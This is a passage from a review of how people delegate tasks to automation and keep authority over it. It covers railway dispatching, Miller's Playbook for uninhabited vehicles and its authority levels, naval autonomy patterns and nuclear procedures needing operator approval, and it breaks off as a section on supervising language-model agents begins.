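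Such a trial should also measure delays, because dividing the work may produce worse timetables. Zieger and Richta rejected methods that resolve conflicts between pairs of trains one after another, because each solution can create new conflicts further along and the quality of the final result is hard to judge. An optimiser can handle all the trains in an area together and calculate how far its solution might be from the best one. This also matters legally, because DB InfraGO must not discriminate between train companies and may have to justify its decisions.

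Zieger and Richta use two neighbouring areas to show how separate decisions can cause delays. Software for the first area lets one train overtake another just before they cross the boundary. Software for the second area still uses their original order to plan a meeting with an oncoming train, so the oncoming train waits a long time. When the two programs exchange their results, the wait becomes shorter, although the overall solution may still not be optimal. A dispatcher who combines several primitives could easily run into hidden dependencies like this one. The indicator for combinability is meant to exclude them, but an analyst can only rate side effects that someone has identified.

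An optimiser can still leave the dispatcher something to direct. In the closure example, the dispatcher could identify the affected trains, set their priorities and rule out certain diversions, then let an optimiser find the best timetable within those limits. This function would fail Wahde and Virgolin's test, because nobody could follow the search. It would also be broader than the primitives Dettling and colleagues have in mind. But the dispatcher would control its inputs, and the railway would keep the advantage of considering all the trains together. A trial could establish whether this is better than a longer sequence of simple functions.

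### How many primitives can a dispatcher manage?

Smaller functions are easier to understand individually, but the dispatcher needs more of them. Five primitives allow 60 ordered sequences of three different primitives, while 15 allow 2,730. Most of these sequences would make no sense, and the plans in an HTA show which ones people normally use. Somebody still has to choose the sequence, supply the inputs and keep track of the results, and some railway emergencies require a decision within minutes. The eighth indicator, cognitive manageability, concerns whether a unit and its combinations would overload people. An analyst can hardly judge this by looking at one unit at a time, because the load depends on how many others there are.

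DAISY suggests that the number of functions may stay manageable. Wahde and Virgolin needed only 15 cognitive actions for all six topics in their tests, and they had defined all 15 by the end of the third topic. They expect the number to grow very slowly as a system takes on more tasks. Six simple kinds of question are not much evidence for this, and looking up a hotel is very different from rerouting trains. DAISY's users also do not have to assemble the actions while they wait for an answer, because somebody has taught the system the whole sequence in advance.

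Railways could prepare sequences in the same way. A dispatcher might keep one for a closed track and another for a broken-down train, and change only the steps that do not fit the day's disruption. Researchers working on uninhabited vehicles have developed and tested named templates of this kind, called plays.

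## Uninhabited vehicles: delegating tasks at different levels of a shared hierarchy

Playbook is an interface for delegating tasks to uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats and ground robots with nobody on board). Christopher Miller, a researcher at the American company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and several colleagues modelled it on the way a coach calls plays in sport. The players know roughly where to run because they have practised the play. It gives them a goal and limits how they may pursue it, and they work out the rest on the field. Playbook offers an operator a set of plays. The operator can call a whole play or specify parts of it, and software plans the rest.

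The practical motive for delegating tasks is to reduce staffing. An uninhabited aircraft has usually needed a crew of two, as *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) points out, but its users would like one person or a small team to supervise several. Nobody can steer five aircraft by hand at once. Full automation would remove the need to steer but would leave the operator with only the monitoring that Bainbridge warned about.

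### Why both sides need the same hierarchy

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argued that delegation requires a hierarchical model of the task that the supervisor and the automation share. The supervisor can then delegate work at whatever level suits the situation. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a business trip. "Get me to LAX on Monday" delegates more than an instruction that also names the booking site and asks for a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. A human assistant can follow either instruction because both people know what a trip involves. Software has to be given this knowledge explicitly, which is the purpose of the task model.

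Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by uninhabited combat aircraft. Its user interface and planner share a stored task model. The operator first chooses one of three plays, such as "airfield denial" (stopping an enemy from using an airfield). The model already contains the usual phases of this mission, which are flying in, attacking and flying out, perhaps with an attack on air defences before or during the main attack. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the model cannot supply.

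At this stage the operator can press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, or open any phase and specify more of it. The inward flight, for instance, consists of a take-off and one or more flights to a location, and the aircraft can fly in formation or separately. The operator might specify formation flight, choose two particular aircraft and leave the route open. The planner then completes the plan within these choices or reports that no such plan exists, for example because the aircraft lack the fuel to reach the target. In the prototype, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

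Miller's team stored the tasks as a hierarchical task network, a format for planning software. It resembles an HTA but can also hold alternative methods for one task, from which the planner chooses. The breakdown ends at behaviours that the vehicle's control software can reliably execute. This stop rule differs from p × c and from the search for primitives because it depends on what the machine can do. A branch could therefore end in a behaviour that works well but that the operator does not understand.

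### Five ways to give an instruction

A supervisor may care about the result, the method or only one detail. Miller distinguishes five ways of delegating, each giving the subordinate a different duty.

| The supervisor gives | The subordinate must | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible | "Put this airfield out of action" |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible | "Fly an airfield denial mission" |
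| A prohibition | Avoid an action or state, or report a failure to do so | "Do not fly through this valley" |
| A stipulation | Include an action or state, or report a failure to do so | "Use this rendezvous point" |
| Priorities | Seek the most valuable result overall | "Weather requests have an importance of 0.2" |

Priorities are useful when a supervisor must give instructions long before knowing the circumstances. Miller's example is a separate system that shares out radio capacity on a battlefield. A commander writes rules that assign an importance to each kind of request, and orders them from the most specific to the most general. The first rule that fits a request sets its importance. Weather requests might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if they come from a reconnaissance task and concern data from one satellite for one division. The railway dispatcher who tells an optimiser to favour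 commuter trains is also delegating by setting priorities.

The combat aircraft prototype accepted only plans and stipulations. Miller expected that adding prohibitions would need little more than a change to the interface, but adding goals required a change to the task model, which stored actions and left their purposes implicit. Annett criticised analysts for the same omission. Aircraft can follow the plan for an airfield denial mission from start to finish and still fail to achieve its goal if the airfield remains usable. Miller's proposed remedy, a hierarchy that alternates goals with plans, would bring the task model closer to HTA.

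### Tasks, resources and authority

A supervisor who delegates a task also has to settle what the subordinate may use and when it must ask. Miller therefore describes delegation along three dimensions:

- **Abstraction** is the level of the task in the hierarchy. "Get pictures of the target" is more abstract than "fly to this waypoint".
- **Aggregation** is the amount of equipment the automation controls, from one camera to a whole squad of aircraft.
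- **Authority** is how far the automation may decide and act without informing or asking the supervisor.

Authority applies to tasks and to equipment separately, so a full description of a delegation specifies the task, the authority over it, the resources, and the authority over them. Sheridan's ten-level scale covers little except authority. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a rough division of the work into four functions, which Miller would replace with the tasks in the hierarchy. Instead of writing "information gathering is highly automated", an engineer could then write that the software decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions.

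Miller proposed seven levels of authority.

| Level | What the automation may do | What the supervisor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | No further part in the task |
| Inform | Decide and act, but must report | Knowledge of what happened, with no veto |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in | The right to stop or change any of it |
| Approval | Plan, then carry out a plan the supervisor has approved | The decision to go ahead |
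| Recommend | Suggest courses of action | The choice of action and of who carries it out |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's own work and offer criticism | All planning and action |
| None | Nothing | The whole task |

Miller's worked example is a play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft with a suitable sensor flies close enough to a target to take pictures. It has four subtasks: get an aircraft into the air, fly to the target, photograph it, and "destage", which ends the mission. The second subtask consists of flying to as many successive waypoints as necessary. In HTA notation, the play is operation 0 and its plan is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4. The first subtask can have a selective plan, because the operator can either launch an aircraft or requisition one that is already flying.

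An operator can call the whole play, assign the four subtasks one at a time, or set each waypoint. These choices differ only in their level of abstraction. The level of authority can also vary between subtasks. This table lists Miller's levels, and its last column shows what they might mean in practice.

| Subtask | Authority | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Achieve airborne | Approval | The software proposes an aircraft and waits for a yes |
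| 2. Fly to target | Full | The software chooses a route and flies it without reporting |
| 3. Photograph target | Recommend | The software suggests camera angles and the operator picks one |
| 4. Destage | Inform | The software ends the mission and reports what it did |

This operator would spend time on the choice of aircraft and the pictures, and none on navigation. The automation's authority can also depend on the equipment. In another of Miller's examples, the automation may freely use an aircraft that belongs to the operator's own company, but must ask before using one that belongs to the battalion. Even if it had full authority to launch an aircraft, it would have to ask if only the battalion's was available.

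Setting all this by hand would take too long. Four subtasks with six usable levels each allow 1,296 combinations, before any choice of equipment. Miller uses defaults instead. Subtasks normally take the authority level of the task above them, and standing policy can limit particular tasks. For example, if the rules of engagement require a person to approve every weapon release, no play can give the automation more than Approval authority for that step. Some levels are technically impossible because nobody can review individual flight control commands in time.

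Override is harder to use safely than its place in the middle of the table suggests. Miller warns that a supervisor may be unable to intervene in time, and that intervening may destabilize the system. The out-of-the-loop problem makes intervening harder still. In 2005 this part of the scheme was still a proposal. Playbook prototypes had let operators move up and down the task hierarchy but mostly kept authority constant.

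### Capturing the flag with simulated robots

*Delegation Architectures* reports no rigorous tests with operators, and in it Miller acknowledged that delegating to a poor subordinate can cause more work than it saves. The first substantial evidence came from RoboFlag, a computer game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flags. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people supervise up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, participants could use plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

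In the first of three experiments, where the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions. The second experiment is the most relevant to the value of a hierarchy because it varied whether people could work at more than one level. People performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

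The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands could be and in whether a play applied to one robot or several, which are two of Miller's three dimensions. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight. Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it many times with random variation. Its predictions of how workload would change between interfaces closely matched the participants' ratings.

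The result with eight robots is a problem for the whole approach, since large teams are the main reason to delegate. One possible explanation is that flexibility takes attention. An operator who stops to set waypoints for one robot leaves three others unattended in a team of four and seven in a team of eight. Choosing the right level is also a task, and the task hierarchy does not include it. Defaults might help more than extra options.

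### Plays compared with manual control

Fern and colleagues tested plays in a more realistic simulation. Six pairs of young men, all regular video game players with no military or flying experience, shared three or five uninhabited aircraft. One member of each pair watched a building entrance in a city and the other watched a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, and fire on any military vehicle that acquired a gun. Before firing, they had to confirm the vehicle's identity with a second aircraft's camera. They also answered chat messages about the mission. They earned 50 points for a correct shot and lost 100 for firing on the wrong vehicle.

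Every pair used three kinds of control. With manual control, they steered each aircraft and camera separately. The second kind added tools for managing cameras, such as a button that pointed two cameras at the same spot. The third offered three plays: watch a place, patrol a route, and prepare to fire on a target. The prepare-to-fire play locked the cameras on the target vehicle and put the laser and missile on standby, but the participant still had to switch on the laser and fire.

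| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in firing on armed vehicles | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to fire, city only | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Overall score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Fern and colleagues conclude that plays gave better performance overall, although the difference in overall score from manual control was not statistically significant. Plays had a clear advantage in marking civilians and halved the time to fire in the city, a measure not included in the overall score. The camera tools also halved this time, and Fern and colleagues attribute both reductions to a feature that helped people point a second camera at the target. A good camera button could therefore provide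 this part of the benefit without a task hierarchy.

People using plays replied faster to chat messages, which suggests they had spare attention, but they missed more messages than people using manual control. Fern and colleagues suggest they may have missed them because of tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one part of a display and neglect the rest, though inexperience with the plays could also be the cause. Workload ratings did not differ between the three kinds of control.

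The overall score rose from 55.2% with three aircraft to 61.7% with five, and reported workload stayed moderate. This does not contradict the RoboFlag result for one person with eight robots, because two people shared the five aircraft.

*M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* (Shively and Sadler, 2020) compares plays with tools and scripts. To fire on a target, an operator with only tools needed six steps, from arming the laser to firing the missile. Short scripts that automated parts of the sequence reduced this to four steps, and a play reduced it to two, selecting "Prosecute Target" and then firing. In simulation, plays gave the shortest reaction times, the lowest workload and the most correct hits on a secondary task. This favours plays more clearly than Fern and colleagues' comparison with manual control does. However, removing steps also removes chances for the operator to notice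 a mistake.

Researchers have also tested plays on real vehicles. Shively and Sadler describe a 2009 proof of concept in California in which plays controlled a small helicopter, a ground robot and two simulated aircraft, and the two real vehicles coordinated the drop of a hanging load. A 2011 test used two real aircraft and two simulated ones. One of its plays, "troops in contact", supports soldiers under fire. In Shively and Sadler's illustration, one aircraft keeps watch and looks for escape routes, another provides a picture of the situation, and a third drops medical supplies. An operator who had to direct each aircraft separately would need many more commands.

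How many vehicles one person could supervise this way remains uncertain. In 2020, ten certified drone pilots talked through several scenarios for Shively and Sadler's project. Their estimates of the most aircraft they could normally manage averaged 12.8 and ranged from 5 to 20. These were opinions about imagined flights. The RoboFlag experiment measured performance, and the benefit of flexible control had disappeared at eight vehicles.

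### When no play fits

In their experiment, Fern and colleagues used three plays that matched the participants' work almost exactly, with one for the building, one for the road and one for firing. They warn that this fit explains much of the benefit. Where tasks change often, a small set of plays is unlikely to suit them, and operators need an easy way to adapt a play. Designers could write more plays, but operators would then have to remember them and choose among them under pressure.

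Poorly fitting plays may also do harm. Operators who rely on plays might lose practice in manual control, or call a familiar play in a situation that needs something else. Fern and colleagues did not make any play fail, so they did not test how well a person could take over the aircraft if one did. Playbook operators would at least get some practice if they used the option of working at a lower level.

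Even a play that fits leaves much unstated. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" pass in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. They can do this in countless ways, and the coach accepts any that counts as a Hail Mary. The coach doesn't have to tell players not to shoot their opponents, because everyone involved knows the rules of football and of society. Miller calls these unstated rules and priorities the "backplane" of an instruction.

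Machines have a much thinner backplane. Some uninhabited aircraft automatically return to a set point if they lose radio contact, or warn the operator when fuel runs low. Miller wanted planners to use such knowledge before a mission starts, for example by warning a pilot that a play will take an aircraft below its fuel reserve. Nobody can list every such rule, though, and Miller concedes that explicit instructions and unstated assumptions will sometimes interact in surprising ways. The automation may then follow the play correctly but still do something no human subordinate would have done.

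Delegation can make surprises easier to notice. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that an operator cannot both follow everything the automation does and save effort, so the instruction should determine what the automation reports. *Trust and Delegation* compares this to an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues. The anaesthetist reviews their plans at the start, hears occasional updates, and accepts interruptions when something departs from the plan. An operator who has called "Overfly target" could ignore a routine change of heading but would want to hear that the camera had failed. This is better than watching raw outputs because the operator has expectations to compare them with, but it does not help with problems that the task model omits.

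### Hoc's objection: whose hierarchy?

Playbook works only if the operator and the software divide the task in the same way. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc argued from experiments in air traffic control that people and machines may not do this. A designer can write a logical hierarchy that does not match how a controller sees the traffic.

An invented example shows how this could cause trouble. Software detects that aircraft A and B will pass too close and offers to resolve the conflict. The controller sees a problem with three aircraft, because the obvious turn for A would take it towards C. If the controller delegates "resolve the conflict between A and B", the software may do so but create a new conflict with C. If the controller keeps the task to protect C, the automation saves no work. The software's level of authority makes little difference, because the mistake is in how the tasks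 are divided.

Hoc's alternative was to delegate functions within the person's representation of the problem. In the example, the controller would group A, B and C and decide that A should pass behind B. The software would then calculate when A must turn and by how much, taking account of C. The controller defines the problem and decides how to solve it, and the automation carries out a limited part of that solution. The arrangement is similar for the railway dispatcher who runs a primitive to find conflicts between diverted trains.

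Playbook offers a partial answer. Its operators do not have to delegate whole tasks, so the controller could ask for a single turn, or delegate the conflict but require that A stay clear of C. Miller and Parasuraman also treat a shared hierarchy as a requirement for delegation, so designers have to build one with the people who do the work. This may not be very hard where a profession has already standardised its tasks. Miller points out that trained pilots who hear "airfield denial" already have a good general picture of the mission.

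But stipulations can only refer to things in the task model. If the model has tasks for pairs of aircraft and none for groups, the controller can work around the software's division of the problem but cannot replace it. Letting users create their own top-level plays would answer more of Hoc's objection. Miller's combat aircraft prototype allowed for this in principle, but the team had not implemented it. Writing new plays would also take time, and an air traffic controller may face a new grouping of aircraft every few minutes. Hoc's approach therefore seems better suited to work in which people define the problem as they go, and Playbook to missions whose structure they know beforehand.

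### Setting authority for a fleet of boats

More recent designs keep Miller's idea that authority should vary with the task. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, develops patterns for dividing work between a naval operator and a fleet of uncrewed boats. It adapts an eight-level NASA scale that divides each decision into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The levels range from a person working without help to automation that receives a mission and cannot be contacted again.

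In the Dutch design, one of these levels is "play delegation". The person sets goals and constraints, and the automation selects a play from a prepared set and begins it unless the person vetoes it in time. The Dutch design and Playbook both use a shared library of tasks, but in Playbook the operator chooses the play.

Van Tuijn and colleagues first built two interfaces. In the "task delegation" version, the automation proposed tasks and the operator selected one. In the "goal delegation" version, the operator set goals, and the automation chose and started tasks that the operator could interrupt. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither version was clearly better throughout, so the researchers combined them and showed the result to two more experts.

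In the combined version, the automation gathers and interprets sensor data largely by itself, but the operator can see the unfiltered picture. It ranks possible actions and gives reasons, and the operator can overrule the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but needs human approval for actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict. The experts preferred different levels for different stages of a decision, which supports Miller's case against a single level for a whole system. However, four experts is a very small sample. Van Tuijn and colleagues also state that they have not fully evaluated the benefits they claim for the combined pattern, and they list a risk that operators will lose track of who is in control.

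In the detailed design, "human-approved execution" means that the system may act after the operator explicitly approves or after a visible countdown runs out. An operator who is busy with another boat could therefore approve an escalatory action by doing nothing. In Miller's scheme, this would be Override authority with a delay, because under Approval the automation cannot proceed without a yes. Planners can lock critical tasks into the human-approved mode before a mission, but the lock offers little protection if the countdown still applies. Designers of automated procedures for nuclear control rooms must also decide, at every step, whether the automation waits for the operator or carries on.

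## Nuclear control rooms: automated procedures with operator approval between steps

Analysts in the nuclear industry were using HTA to help decide what to automate by 1992, when Fewins, Mitchell and Williams described assessing operators' workload at a newly commissioned power station. They used a version of HTA to identify 56 critical tasks. Annett reports that a combination of interface design, staffing levels and automation dealt with the problems they found.

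### What the regulator asks for

In the United States, task analysis is part of the safety review of a new plant. Interest in it grew after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when investigators concluded that the operators had struggled to understand what was happening. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now use a guide, NUREG-0711, that divides the human factors work on a plant into 12 elements, including task analysis, staffing and training. Roth, O'Hara and colleagues (2020) explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a report for the NRC, that reviewers check that the applicant has identified the tasks staff perform and the alarms, information, controls and other support each task requires. Ten criteria cover matters such as how the applicant has divided the tasks, how the tasks relate to each other, and how much time and effort they take.

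These requirements correspond roughly to the parts of an operation in HTA. An alarm can supply the input, a control makes the action possible, and a display gives the feedback. A reviewer checking each operation could notice, for example, that a design included a switch to close a valve but no indication that the valve had closed.

Roth and colleagues describe four weaknesses of HTA and the other traditional methods behind NUREG-0711. The methods concentrate on observable activity, although automation is turning operators into supervisors whose work is mostly mental. They tend to describe tasks as designers and trainers think people should perform them. They reveal little about what makes a situation difficult beyond time pressure or too many things to do at once. They also suit planned activities better than unanticipated events, which can pose the greatest risk.

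Roth and colleagues therefore examined cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for describing the knowledge, decisions and strategies that a task requires. They want it to supplement the older methods. Annett would probably see less of a gap, because a selective plan in HTA already implies that the operator knows which rule to apply. But a plan can specify one branch for a leaking pipe and another for a faulty sensor without describing how an experienced operator tells the two apart.

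### How a computer-based procedure works

With a paper procedure, an operator reads a step, finds the right instrument, compares its reading with the text, acts, and marks their place. Finding the instrument can be demanding because a control room may have more than 8,000 displays and controls. Computer-based procedures do some of this work. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) lists functions such as keeping the operator's place, verifying that the operator has the correct component, doing calculations, and enabling only the steps that apply to the current situation.

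In a highly automated procedure, the system displays a step, reads the relevant instruments and checks whether the step's condition holds. It then proposes a result or an action. At a stop point, it waits for the operator's approval before it acts and moves to the next step.

NRC guidance distinguishes five levels of automation: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. In an NRC report, *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared operation by consent with operation by exception. Under consent, the participant had to approve or override each of the automation's decisions. Under exception, the procedure went ahead unless the participant objected within a set time. In Miller's scheme, these would be the Approval and Override levels of authority.

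One of the procedures Watkins and colleagues used makes a small change to a plant's power output, as operators might do when demand for electricity rises or falls. The only real decision is whether the proposed rate of change is below 50 megawatts (MW) per minute, the safe limit for the experiment.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task acknowledged | Operator | Confirms the task on the procedure screen |
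| 2. Authorisation started | Operator | Taps "OPER AUTO" on the control panel |
| 3. Rate proposed | Automation | Shows a rate of change |
| 4. Rate compared with the limit | Operator | Clicks "true" if it is below 50 MW per minute and "false" if it is above |
| 5. Change authorised | Operator | Taps "GO" after a "true" |
| 6. Change refused | Operator | Taps "RESET" after a "false" |

The plan is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 > (5 / 6), where "/" marks a choice. Raising output from 600 to 650 MW, for example, takes 75 seconds at 40 MW per minute. At 80 MW per minute it takes less than 40 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake after tapping "GO".

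The same procedure could run by exception, with the automation starting the change after a countdown unless the operator stopped it. The two versions would differ only if the operator did nothing, in which case the automation would start the change instead of waiting for approval.

| Operator's response to an unsafe rate | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Checks it and refuses | No change | No change |
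| Does not respond | No change | Unsafe change begins |
| Approves it without checking | Unsafe change begins | Unsafe change begins |

Requiring approval protects the plant when the operator is busy elsewhere, but not when the operator approves out of habit. The procedure also has no step for confirming that the output has reached its new level. This made no difference in the experiment because the simulator did not model reactor physics, but in a real plant it would be the missing feedback that Annett warned about.

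### Waiting for approval or waiting for an objection

Watkins and colleagues first tested the two levels on 45 university students who had never run a reactor. Each student acted as one member of a three-person crew, with researchers playing the other two, and worked through a simplified emergency procedure for a complete loss of alternating-current power. Of its 25 steps, 17 involved checking the state of an instrument or control, four watching an instrument for a change, and four operating a control. The automation supported every step but gave the wrong result on two of the checks. The students also had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20%.

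Every participant was supposed to try both levels of automation. The table combines figures from the NRC report with figures on the gauges from *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, a journal article about the same experiment.

| Measure | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 8.8 s | 7.3 s |
| Time pressure, rated 0–100 | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Overall workload, rated 0–100 | 22.2 | 25.4 |
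| Gauge changes acknowledged | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| Time to acknowledge a gauge | 12.5 s | 10.1 s |

People reacted faster under management by exception but felt more time pressure. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object was itself demanding. Overall workload and the share of gauge changes acknowledged showed no statistically significant differences. The difference in time to acknowledge a gauge is marked as significant in the article but not in the NRC report. Trust in the automation was similar at both levels.

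Watkins and colleagues measured performance in this experiment by reaction time, but the faster reactions are hard to interpret because participants may have checked less. A measure of whether they caught the two wrong results would have been more informative.

Their next experiment, with 31 people who also had no reactor experience, did measure accuracy and used consent throughout. The procedure had 45 steps, including 20 power changes like the one above, and the automation made six errors. Participants judged the power changes almost perfectly but did less well at watching an instrument for five minutes at a time. They rated their workload as very low, yet noticed only about 60% of the changes in the gauges.

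Watkins and colleagues report "automation dependence" of about 94% on the checking steps. They define this as the share of steps on which people followed the automation's recommendation, but their formula adds correct approvals to correct rejections, which measures accuracy. Two of the 17 recommendations were wrong, so a person who approved every check without looking would score 15 out of 17, or 88%. If the 94% comes from this formula, the average participant got about 16 right and must have caught at least one of the two errors. In that case, approval was not purely automatic, but up to half of the errors may have got through.

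The label "consent" can mislead, because on steps that involved operating a control, the automation completed the action itself if the participant had not done so within ten seconds. The participant still had to judge the automation's report, but might do so after the valve had moved. The countdown in the Dutch naval design had a similar problem.

### Experiments with professional operators

Students can follow simple steps, but testing them cannot show how people with years of training respond when a plant behaves strangely. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four older simulator studies, two of which varied the automation of procedures.

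The first study took place in 2002 on a simulator at the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but had no measurable effect on the handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. The sample was very small, participants worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures. Their background is also unclear, since Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

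The second experiment, also in 2002, underlies the dispute over whether automation makes failures harder to handle. Licensed crews at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway used a computerised procedure system at four settings, one manual and three increasingly automated. Jamieson and Skraaning later reported that situation awareness rose with automation and that the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. But the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties at the more automated settings.

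Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, pointed out that the procedure system never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, and a working procedure system might well help a crew deal with that. They also objected that the situation awareness questions were about which measurements were important, which a well-trained operator might know without knowing their current values. With eight crews in each group, the experiment might have missed real effects on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's defence is that similar methods had detected the expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory.

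The first objection is the most serious for stop points. An operator who approves a step is supposed to catch the procedure system's mistakes, but this experiment included no mistakes to catch. The student experiments did, but their participants could not diagnose a plant. Neither kind of study shows how well a licensed crew would catch a wrong step.

*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, by Qing, Liu and colleagues, compared emergency procedures at three levels of automation. According to Watkins and colleagues, more automation reduced workload compared with paper procedures but also reduced situation awareness, the opposite of the Halden result.

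Jamieson and Skraaning also looked at a 2009 study in which much more extensive automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, while operators helped only when something failed. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track, using performance scores, simulator logs, video, interviews and button presses by an expert observer. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After specialists examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The operators had never worked with automation like this, so the study could not detect the loss of skills over years that concerned Bainbridge.

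Even classifying a scenario's level of automation can be difficult. In a 1998 study, three specialists classified six simulator scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification by counting and timing the activity of automatic devices and the operators' manual actions. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

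### Showing operators what the automation is doing

An operator can hardly approve a step sensibly without knowing what the automation has done so far, so operators need automation that reveals its goals, activities and effects. Engineers often call such automation transparent, but Skraaning and colleagues note that in some fields the word has the opposite meaning, describing technology that works so smoothly that users do not notice it. They call the first kind "seeing-into" transparency and the second "seeing-through" transparency.

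The benefits of automation transparency seem to depend on the type of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews benefited in the first two, which made small automatic devices more visible, such as temperature controllers and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The benefits did not reappear in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing.

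One possible reason is that operators can easily relate a controller's state to a single pump or valve, while a display about procedure automation gives them something else to follow. A 2010 experiment by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau, summarised by Watkins and colleagues, is consistent with this. A more transparent display improved operators' situation awareness and trust but made them worse at detecting disturbances, perhaps because they were watching the automation instead of the plant.

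The contrast between devices and whole procedures resembles the railway researchers' preference for small primitives over a single large controller. It supports that preference only weakly, because the three experiments did not ask crews to choose or combine the devices. Showing more information also left the crew's role unchanged, and Dettling and colleagues objected to relying on explanations for the same reason.

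### Does approval become routine?

The experiments probably make approval look more engaging than it would be in a working control room. The students' automation was wrong about once in every ten steps, and they knew it was imperfect. If a real system were wrong once in 10,000 steps, an operator who approved 25 steps per procedure would see one error in every 400 procedures, and would have little reason to expect one in the next. Watkins and colleagues saw no clear harm in their short sessions, but thought that low workload, and the low arousal suggested by brain measurements, could lead to more errors over a full shift.

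Adding stop points can make this worse. In the power-change procedure, the operator taps or clicks at least five times, but only one of these actions requires judgement. The others show that the operator is present, but not that they are thinking about the rate.

A task hierarchy could help designers put stop points only where they matter. The NRC's definition of operation by exception already reserves operator approval for critical decisions, and designers could identify these with the p × c rule, where p would be the probability that the automation gets a step wrong and c the cost of carrying out the mistake. In an invented example, a plant accepts an expected loss of up to £50 per procedure from any one step.

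| Automated step | p | c | p × c | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a valve is open | 0.001 | £1,000 | £1 | No |
| Set the rate of a power change | 0.001 | £500,000 | £500 | Yes |

Approval reduces the expected loss only if operators catch mistakes. If they catch a fraction q of them, the remaining expected loss is (1 − q) × p × c. For the power change, this is £250 at q = 0.5. To reduce it to £50, operators would have to catch 90% of mistakes.

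A person is a poor safeguard for this step because a computer can easily compare a number with 50, and an interlock could block every higher rate. The operator's approval would be more useful for judgments the software cannot make, such as whether work elsewhere in the plant makes this a bad time to change the power. Operators would then have fewer decisions to approve, and each would need some thought.

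### Fewer operators and more capable software

New reactor designs will make these choices more important. Roth and colleagues expect some of them to have fewer staff, with one operator possibly managing several reactors. Procedures for different reactors could then reach stop points at the same time. An operator busy with one reactor might delay another under management by consent, or miss the chance to object under management by exception. The students did poorly on the gauge task despite their low workload, which suggests that automating one task does not guarantee that people will attend to another. The gauge task had no automated help, though, and licensed operators might do better.

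AI software would also change what the operator approves. Idaho National Laboratory has developed support systems that assess a plant's condition and recommend actions without carrying them out. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* proposes a framework for judging whether AI-driven automation in nuclear operations and maintenance deserves trust. It classifies systems by function, type of algorithm and level of autonomy. The type of algorithm matters at a stop point because an operator can check a proposed rate against a written limit, but may have no such standard for a neural network's diagnosis based on hundreds of sensors.

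People write and review the steps of a conventional computer-based procedure before an emergency. If AI writes the steps during the emergency, the operator has to judge the plan as well as its execution, as people who supervise language-model agents already do.

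## Language-model agents: reviewing and approving a plan step by step

A language-model agent combines a language model with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents first write a plan as a list of steps. The user edits and approves the list, and the agent carries it out while the user watches. Like a task hierarchy, the list divides the work into named parts that a person can reword, remove or reorder. But the agent writes the list for a single occasion, and nobody has studied the work beforehand.

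### The loop and where a person can intervene

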